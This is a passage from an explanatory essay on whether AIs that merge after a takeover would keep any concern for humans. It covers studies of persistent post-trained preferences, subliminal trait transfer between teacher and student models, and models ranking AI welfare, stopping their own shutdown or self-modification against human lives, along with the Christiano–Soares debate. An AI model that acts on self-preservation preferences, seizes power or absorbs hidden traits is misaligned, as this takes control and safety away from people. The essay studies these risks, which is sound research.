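In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether more training can undo a preference. They began with eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then gave each version a final stage of training on data that again ranged from 0% to 100%.

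| Training path | Amplification of the majority | Restoring an even balance in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Stronger | Roughly balanced data suffice |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | Stronger | Takes a clear majority of opposing answers if the preference is extreme |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | Weaker | About as effective as DPO, except from the most extreme start |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Hardest, and sometimes impossible with any mixture |
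| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, then DPO | Stronger | Harder than with either method alone |

After a second round of fine-tuning, every version became evenly balanced when 40% to 60% of the new answers were Democratic, but DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. GRPO may have had a weak effect because when a model already gives the same answer every time, all its samples earn the same reward, so there is no difference to learn from.

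Leading developers post-train their models in many stages, so what a model learns early in post-training could survive much of the later training. A concern for people that came from human text and early examples could persist this way, but a flaw could persist just as easily. Companies that start from someone else's finished model may also inherit preferences that their own training never addresses.

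### Two models with the same weights

If post-training determines what a model prefers, two models with the same base weights and different post-training should have different preferences. Hung made this prediction before collecting any answers in the study that varied only the format of the questions. The study had one pair of models to test it, Meta's own assistant Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which Nous Research built on the same base weights.

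The two models' rankings of 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05. Llama's ranking correlated far more strongly with those of models that share none of its weights, at 0.60 with DeepSeek's model, 0.58 with Zhipu's GLM and 0.57 with GPT. Taken at face value, this means that base weights have almost no effect on the rankings and that companies' post-training makes unrelated models' rankings more similar.

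The figure is too unreliable to support that conclusion. Hermes gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions, and 32.4% of its responses hit the length limit. Its highest correlation with any model was 0.26, as one would expect if its ranking were mostly noise. If only a tenth of the variation in that ranking reflected stable preferences, even a model with identical preferences and no noise of its own would show a correlation of about 0.3 with it. The test also covered only 15 outcomes, so a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. Hung suggests repeating the test with a higher length limit.

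However, the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied kept a leaning from their base models even after extensive training on identical data. Both results could be right, because a preference for words about love or freedom differs from a ranking of outcomes such as shutdown and human oversight.

The five models that answered nearly everything give firmer results. The average correlation among the three Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, was 0.84. The correlation between GPT and Gemini was 0.80, and the average between a Chinese and an American model was 0.74, so country of origin made some difference, but not a large one. The closest pair was Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi, at 0.95. This could be because the two companies rewarded similar conduct or because both models learned from the same source.

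### Models that learn from other models

Companies reuse one another's work. Some build on open base models, as Nous Research did. Some train on the outputs of stronger models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled its R1 model into smaller models from other families. Companies also use the same public preference data. In the UltraFeedback dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated about 256,000 responses, so a developer who uses those ratings is training a model to favor the responses GPT-4 rated highly.

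We can estimate how much reuse reduces the effective number of independent AIs, using the variance formula from before. Take ten AIs with equal power, and suppose that five of them learned partly from a sixth, while the other four are independent. Let each student's ε have a correlation of 0.5 with the teacher's, and of 0.25 with every other student's. The variance of the merged weight is then

(10 + 2 × [5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25])σ² / 100 = 0.2σ²

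where the 10 inside the brackets is the number of pairs among the five students. The variance for ten independent AIs would be 0.1σ², so these ten count as five. If the students copied the teacher's ε exactly, the ten would count as only two and a half.

A student model that copies its teacher's concern for people probably also copies the teacher's interest in finishing tasks and any odd goals the teacher has. Reuse is therefore a less promising source of shared concern for people than human writing or similar rewards, either of which might make models agree about people while leaving them different in other respects.

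Liu and colleagues tested whether preferences pass from teacher to student when the training data don't mention them. For each division of opinion and each training path, they chose as teachers two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that leaned towards opposite groups. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions each from WinoGrande (common sense) and MMLU (general knowledge), and 5,000 school mathematics problems. The researchers trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on one set of answers at a time, then gave them the opinion survey.

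The students of opposite teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers did. This held for every training path, type of group, student model and set of questions, including survey questions that the teachers' training had not covered. The effect was weakest in the Qwen student and strongest for opinions about religion.

In two of the three sets, WinoGrande and MMLU, the answers are option labels, so a teacher that had come to favour, say, the first option could have passed on that habit, which could then skew a survey. But the mathematics answers were free text, and the students still came to differ.

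### Traits that pass through numbers

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output to leave only numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the model on it. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a misaligned model also made a copy misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

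The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and a short calculation shows why. Let d be the change in connection strengths that turned the base model into the teacher. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs differ from the base model's by about Jd, where J is a table that lists how much each output changes when each strength changes. A student that starts from the same base model and takes one small step to reduce its squared error in imitating those outputs changes its own strengths by

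s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is d · s = η|Jd|², which is never negative. So whatever the inputs are, the student moves towards the teacher or, if the teacher's outputs on those inputs are no different from the base model's, doesn't move at all. Learning to imitate a list of numbers drags the student some way towards everything else that changed in the teacher.

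The calculation doesn't apply to a student from another base model, which has different strengths and a different J, so the transfer from Llama teachers to Qwen and OLMo students is surprising. Perhaps answers to real problems, unlike random numbers, carry traces that any model can learn from, such as characteristic mistakes or ways of explaining a step. The experiment could also detect small effects because it compared students whose teachers had opposite leanings.

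This transfer may be easy to disrupt. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced the effect to a small number of places where teachers with different leanings would have written different tokens, and found that paraphrasing usually suppressed it. A company that rewrites another model's outputs before training on them might therefore pass on much less of that model's leanings. None of these experiments measured whether a student becomes more willing to give up something for people, so the transfer of ε is an extrapolation from results on owl preferences and survey answers.

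### Habits of service and goals that last

The merger scenario assumes that the AIs have taken most of the power in the world against their developers' wishes. Post-training was supposed to prevent that, so at least part of it has failed in these AIs. The outcome for humans depends on whether their training to treat people well lasted, and whether it gave them a goal or only a habit.

An assistant may help a user because it values the user's welfare, because it has learned to follow instructions, or because helpful answers earn high scores. All three motives produce the same behavior and the same reward during training. OpenAI acknowledges, in its account of why models depart from the Spec, that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A negotiation among AIs over the future of the solar system would be a very new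 situation, with no user, instructions or score. Only an AI that values people for their own sake would have a reason to use its bargaining power to benefit them.

If AIs seize power, that is evidence about what they want. Suppose that post-training gives 60% of AIs real concern for people, and that 5% of those would seize power if they could, compared with 30% of the AIs without such concern. Then 3% of all AIs would seize power and care about people (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03), and 12% would seize power and not care (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12). Only one in five of the AIs that would seize power cares about people. If concern made no difference to the chance of a takeover, the proportion would stay at 60%.

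The two companies' statements imply different approaches to this point. A model that obeys people but has no wish of its own to benefit them has less reason to overrule them for their own good. If it stops obeying, though, it may have no other reason to favour humans. Anthropic also wants Claude to support human oversight, but hopes Claude would still care about people if it stopped supporting oversight. If the training worked, such an AI leaves humans better off in a merger. It might also be somewhat more likely to take over with good intentions, and a distorted idea of human welfare would then do more damage.

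A habit of considerate writing could still become a goal when AIs build a successor. They have to describe what the successor should value, and models trained for years to write considerately might include human welfare in the draft without much wanting it. If the clause took few resources, the other parties might leave it in. This offers little hope, because no party would defend the clause if another noticed it and wanted the resources.

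Experiments by Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on how well a trained preference lasts. They tried to flip the political answers of Llama models in several ways, and grouped the results by what the models had preferred after the first and last stages of post-training. Some models trained in three stages had ended up with the opposite of their first preference. An instruction to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer flipped only about 6% of these models' answers. Further training on the other party's answers flipped 83% in models that had changed from Republican to Democratic, and 62% in those that had changed from Democratic to Republican. The same training flipped 25% to 28% in models that had kept one preference throughout. Models that had started out neutral and later taken a side were easier to sway by instruction, which flipped 54% of answers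 in those that had come to lean Democratic and 15% in those that had come to lean Republican. Further training flipped 41% and 44%, respectively. These are survey answers from a small model, but if concern for people works similarly, an AI that was indifferent to people until late in its training might lose its concern for them through an instruction alone. If the AI had instead been hostile earlier in training, its concern could seem firm in conversation and still give way when the AI, or whoever builds its successor, trains it again.

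## Checking that the shared preference is concern for humans

The formula for the merged weight gives each AI its own ε but uses the same H, the value of an outcome for humans, for all of them. If the AIs' concern is for different things, their terms no longer add up in full. A merger could then dilute concern for humans even if every AI had some.

### Ten AIs with three ideas of "humans"

Suppose ten equally powerful AIs each put a weight of 0.001 on what they call humans. Two want living people to get what they wish for, five want human approval, and three want the kind of conversation humans have. The merged AI values an outcome at Σ wᵢεᵢHᵢ, with a separate Hᵢ for each AI. The table compares three ways of using the same small amount of resources, with invented scores from 0 to 1.

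| Use of the resources | Wishes (2 AIs) | Approval (5 AIs) | Conversation (3 AIs) | Value to the merged AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live freely on Earth | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| People live on a drug that makes them approve of everything | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00058 |
| Computers simulate human talk and nobody is alive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0003 |

The outcome with free people has the highest value, 0.0007, which is 70% of what it would be if all ten AIs cared about people's wishes. Only two of the AIs want this outcome for its own sake. The other eight contribute 0.0005 of the total because free people also approve of things and talk to each other, which those AIs value.

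Suppose the merged AI then learns to build artificial minds that do nothing but approve. The approval AIs count these minds as human, and get ten times as much approval from them as from drugged people. The merged AI also writes software that produces ten times as much conversation as the earlier simulations. If the AIs' preferences are linear and we rescale the scores so that the new best option scores 1, free people score 0.07 for approval and 0.05 for conversation. Their value to the merged AI falls to 0.00025, while the approving minds have a value of 0.0005 and the new software 0.0003. Free people now rank last, although no AI's preferences have changed.

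If the AIs' preferences were satiable, and the old best was already enough, the new inventions would make no difference.

### Helping people and pleasing them

The approval version is a realistic worry because post-training rewards answers that people like. In their comparison of 20 models, Wang and colleagues also studied which features of a question attract models. They measured preferences in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. An option that is D points behind another is chosen with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

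Questions that gave the models a chance to be very helpful gained 204 points, and questions with a high risk of harm lost 120. The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed. We would expect all of this from models that care about people. But questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome lost 310 points, so a model would choose one over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. All 20 models showed this aversion.

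The analysis held the other features constant, including how much an answer could help, so the models seem to avoid displeasing people even when answering could do those people some good. A doctor who avoided every patient with bad test results would keep patients happy but do a lot of harm. The evidence is limited because the models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels. They disliked obscene questions even more, at 463 points, so some of these preferences may be matters of taste. Still, if the AIs in a merger had all learned to want approval, that preference would keep its full weight.

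### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated how much a little kindness from AIs would be worth. Christiano defines kindness narrowly, as caring about what existing weak beings want, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. He thinks people would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weaker creatures. An AI might need to spend only a trillionth for existing people to have good lives. Christiano finds it odd to be 90% confident that AIs will spend less than a trillionth, since humans, the only minds of this kind we have observed, are at least a million times kinder than that.

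He also argues that minds have many different preferences, and that each is another chance for some kindness. If a mind had a million independent preferences of equal weight, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was kind. A single kind preference would have only a millionth of the total weight, and training would put little pressure on it because so small a preference hardly affects performance. But if the preferences all came from the same few causes, there would be far fewer independent chances, as with AIs that share their training.

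Yudkowsky has attributed human kindness to about ten accidents of our history, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less exceptional, since other minds would probably have some causes of their own. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people who are often kind, in a setting where everyone expects them to seem kind. He finds one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution mostly shaped people before they were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If kindness were often a disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear.

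Human treatment of animals is a mixed precedent. People spend money on protecting cows and far more on eating them, so a preference worth a millionth of our resources has not given most cows good lives. Christiano argues that people kill cows because they benefit from it, and would not do so for an arbitrarily small gain. Whether humans would fare better than cows then depends on what the AIs want from them. An AI that only needed to build around people could spare them with very few resources, but one that wanted their approval would have a reason to interfere with them.

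Soares calls the trait "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" assumes too much. He agrees that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. But an AI could also grant everyone's wishes and leave only the most careful people alive and well. It would have to decide whether to satisfy the preferences people state, the ones their choices reveal, or the ones they would have after long reflection. Satisfying a baby's preferences might keep the baby from ever growing up.

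Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He guesses that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. Helping the aliens our way might take no more resources than helping them their way, so even devoting a lot of resources to them would not guarantee that they got what they wanted.

Christiano and Soares disagree about what fraction of the possible kinds of kindness is good for people. If it is only one in a thousand, the chance in the earlier calculation that our imaginary mind has a good one falls from 63% to 0.1%. Christiano thinks the fraction is much larger. Someone trying to help who finds that the beneficiaries hate the plan will normally try another one, even without a theory of what the beneficiaries would want after ideal reflection. Soares worries more about a series of steps that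 people endorse one at a time, but that takes them somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Soares and Christiano disagree less about whether humans would survive than about whether they would have good lives. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards expecting that an AI with random goals would keep existing humans around and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

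### Some human values at full weight

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. An AI might give all of our values a low weight, or it might have only some of them. The formula with ε and H describes the first kind of AI, and they warn against mistaking the second kind for the first. They imagine an AI that values everything we do except novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

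They also argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who love nature might still use advanced technology to get rid of parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them to suit its other preferences. This is a problem for Christiano's argument from variety, because the AI might not set aside a small share of its resources for a kind preference, free from interference by its other preferences.

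Even an AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" could interpret this in many ways. Yudkowsky and Soares describe seven, as illustrations and not as predictions:

- It grants every wish within some budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It separates people so that they can't kill each other, and most of them ruin their minds or lives with careless wishes.
- It builds a small world that satisfies people's spite and vengefulness along with their love.
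- It governs people forever by the values of the 2020s.
- It lets humanity change, but steers the changes towards its own odd tastes.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous ones.
- It uploads everyone into a simulation, where the first people to master the system become permanent dictators.

Most of these futures are bad, but in four of the seven, people are still alive in their own bodies. Others in the debate between Christiano and Soares replied to Soares with a similar point, arguing that the wish not to die is so simple and deep that almost any way of measuring human preferences should detect it. They added that people protect endangered species while doing very little to give the individual animals what they want, and that a helper who is unsure what another species wants can always leave it alone.

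If an AI cares about existing people at all, these replies are fairly convincing that people would survive, but less convincing that they would live well. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would care. They see the human tendency to pick up preferences from any concept we come across as a quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and our tribal past, and mostly don't expect AIs to have it.

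### Whether models value AIs above humans

The object of a shared concern could also be broader than humans, or not include them. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by estimating exchange rates from the utilities they had fitted to models' choices. For each good X, such as the wellbeing of a particular person, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the quantity of the good and a and b are constants for that good. Two quantities have an exchange rate of one for the other when their utilities are equal. The researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, where one unit is a year in full health. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

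An exchange rate of this kind can be large even when the preference behind it is slight. If two goods have the same a, and their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). With an a of 0.1 and a d of 0.23, the model would trade ten units of one good for one of the other. But if the combined spread of the two utilities is one unit, the model chooses the favoured good only 59% of the time when the quantities are equal. The large ratio comes partly from the model's weak response to quantity, so we need to know a and the choice rates to tell whether a large exchange rate reflects a strong preference.

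The method has drawn several other criticisms, mostly of a companion result in which GPT-4o seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with GPT-4o on two rating scales. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

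The two results may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models often express indifference by always picking the first option or always picking the second. They asked the questions in both orders, so complete indifference would have produced an even split. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that appears only when it has to choose, which is also when the formula above exaggerates. Nobody seems to have offered models the neutral option when the choice is between humans and AIs.

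Another critic reran some of the experiments and objected to asking the model which of two observations about the world it would prefer. News that someone in the United States has been saved from malaria also implies that someone there had malaria, which is rare there and might mean an outbreak. A model could therefore prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing American lives less. When the critic rewrote the question to make clear that only one group could be saved, the gaps between countries shrank a great deal. The paper's lead author replied that the original questions mentioned only terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and that a version about people "who would otherwise die" gave similar results. He also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when the models could reason before answering.

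The objection about news could apply even more strongly to AI wellbeing. News that an AI has gained a year of healthy life implies that AIs can have wellbeing, and a model might consider that important whether or not it favours AIs.

### Newer tests of the same trade-offs

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* comes closest to a replication on current models. The study presented 50 outcomes to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, giving AIs more computing power, and stopping a shutdown of the model. Each model answered in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

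When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. The researchers count preventing self-modification among the model's own interests, but a person worried about AI safety might also want to prevent it. The result is better evidence that Claude's preferences are unstable than that they are selfish. Claude's exchange rates were the least stable of the five models'. Its typical rate changed 3.68-fold between settings, compared with 1.69-fold for the smallest Llama model. For one in twenty pairs of outcomes, Claude's rate changed at least 76-fold.

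The subjects we most want to compare, human life and self-preservation, were among the least stable, along with animal welfare.

Models may not even have consistent preferences about themselves. Hung cites an earlier study by Mikaelson and colleagues that used trade-offs written for AIs and found coherent preferences in 10.4% of the combinations of model and category, and none at all in 54.2%. Asking models directly for an exchange rate doesn't solve the problem. In Hung's own experiment, they gave usable answers to only 71.9% of those questions, compared with 92.3% of the questions that asked them to rate a penalty described in words.

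A consistent preference for AIs would matter in a merger mainly if it covered AIs in general, because merging weakens each AI's preference for itself but not a preference they all share. Suppose each of ten AIs gives a weight of 0.002 to its own welfare, 0.002 to the welfare of all AIs, and 0.001 to human welfare. After the merger, each AI's own welfare has a weight of only 0.0002, because the other nine don't share that aim. Human welfare then counts five times as much as any one AI's, up from half as much. But the welfare of AIs in general keeps its weight of 0.002, so human welfare still counts only half as much as that.

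Strict neutrality between humans and AIs would not be entirely reassuring either. An AI with linear preferences that valued a good year of life equally in any mind would use its resources wherever they produced the most good years. It might therefore favor digital minds over people, since digital minds might need much less.

### AI-written and human-written options

A model might also favour what AIs produce. Wang and colleagues designed their questions for another purpose, but the questions give some evidence of this. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from people on Quora. A language model wrote the other 20, working backwards from the models' free essays. Those 20 are the reflective questions that nearly every model liked best, often by hundreds of Elo points.

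The models may have been responding to the subjects of the questions, how well they were written, or whether an AI wrote them. The models liked well-written questions in general, and the AI-written group was about their favourite subjects. To separate these explanations, a test would have people and AIs write on the same subjects, have human judges rate the quality, and check whether models still preferred the AI-written text at equal quality. If they did, AIs that chose suppliers or employees might steer money towards other AIs, and so raise the power weights of AIs before any merger. Even so, preferring AI-written text is very different from wanting to make AIs better off.

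### When small differences become large

Two AIs could agree about nearly every ordinary outcome and still want very different things once they could bring about unusual ones. How much this matters depends on how the differences are distributed.

Suppose AIs A and B score outcomes on bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. If A picks its favourite from 100 outcomes, that outcome scores about 2.5 for A and 2.3 for B. B's own favourite would have scored about 2.5 for B, so B loses about 0.25 by letting A choose. If A picks from a million outcomes, its favourite scores about 4.9 for A and 4.4 for B, and B's loss roughly doubles to 0.49. But B still likes A's choice far more than an ordinary outcome, and more than its own favourite from the 100.

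The result is much worse if there are rare exceptions. Suppose one outcome in a million has a feature that adds 100 to A's score and nothing to B's. The correlation across all outcomes falls only from 0.900 to 0.896, and a test with 1,000 outcomes has about a 0.1% chance of including an exception. But a search through ten million outcomes would almost certainly find one, and A would choose it even if B gave it only an average score. The earlier example of minds that do nothing but approve is one such exception. Even a correlation very close to 1 on everyday questions can't rule out such exceptions.

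Some evidence suggests that models have unusual tastes at the extremes. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* describes images, texts and other inputs that models seemed to enjoy to an extreme degree. The models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to inputs about curing cancer. This suggests that searching for what a model likes best can lead far from what people would consider most valuable. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models would choose a cosy afternoon over a cure, since people also sometimes prefer a pleasant story to an important one.

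### Survival as a modest target

Keeping people alive doesn't require the AIs to agree on the best possible outcome, because a merged AI with the resources of many galaxies could do several things at once. In the example with ten AIs, it could run its approving minds and its conversation software elsewhere and leave living people alone, which would take about a billionth of its resources. The two AIs that care about people's wishes contribute a weight of 0.0002, which is much more than this requires if their concern is satiable. The other eight AIs' only reason to object is the tiny loss of resources.

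This works because the approval AIs in that example accept any mind that approves. If they wanted approval only from people alive today, new minds would be no use to them. With the scores in the table, free people would still have the higher total value, 0.0007 to 0.00058. But if a better drug made people ten times as approving, free people's approval score would fall to 0.07 and their total value to about 0.0004, so the merged AI would drug everyone.

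An AI that cares about particular people has a reason to keep them alive, and perhaps a reason to change them. An AI that cares about anything sufficiently human would see living people as replaceable, but would also find it easier to leave them alone. If both kinds of AI merged, people's survival seems considerably safer than their freedom. The AIs could still fail to agree on keeping living people alive if most of their versions of concern gave those people no value and keeping them alive took much more than a billionth of the resources.

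### After the AIs revise their goals

An AI that can redesign itself might also reconsider what it means by human welfare. One participant in the debate about kindness expects the idea of caring about existing weak beings to stop making sense under that kind of scrutiny. He compares it to a past society expecting its descendants to respect the gods of the sky. The descendants stopped respecting the gods because they no longer thought the concept referred to anything, not because they had become callous. He also expects the result of such reflection to depend so much on the starting point that even two people might reach different conclusions.

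Greenblatt replied that most people, after reflection, would probably still want to preserve people who wish to go on living. He added that many agents might make binding deals before they finished reflecting, so their earlier preferences would keep some influence. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They mostly wouldn't expect a preference for free people getting what they want to survive once an early AI began to modify itself, even if the AI had picked up that preference.

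Current models give only weak evidence about this. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were more opposed to reversals of strong preferences. An AI like that might protect its concern for humans, along with any mistake in its concept of humans. But it might see reflecting on its values as a way to understand them better, and so allow changes that it would have resisted if someone else had proposed them.

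Competition could also change the AIs' goals. If AIs build successors for many generations before they learn to cooperate, those best at seizing resources will multiply, and a slight concern for humans could disappear. The usual reply is that an AI with such a concern can compete just as hard as one without it and act on the concern later. That holds only if sparing humans takes very few resources, which might not be true in an all-out race.

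The order in which the AIs merge and reflect could therefore decide whether humans keep any weight. Suppose ten AIs each give concern for living people a weight ε of 0.001, and each has an independent 30% chance of keeping that concern after reflection. If they reflect before merging, there is a 97% chance that at least one still cares. If they merge first, only their single successor reflects, and the chance that any concern remains is 30%. The average merged weight is 0.0003 either way, but if humans need only a little weight to survive, they are much safer when the AIs reflect first. The order makes no difference if AIs with similar training would all reach the same conclusion.
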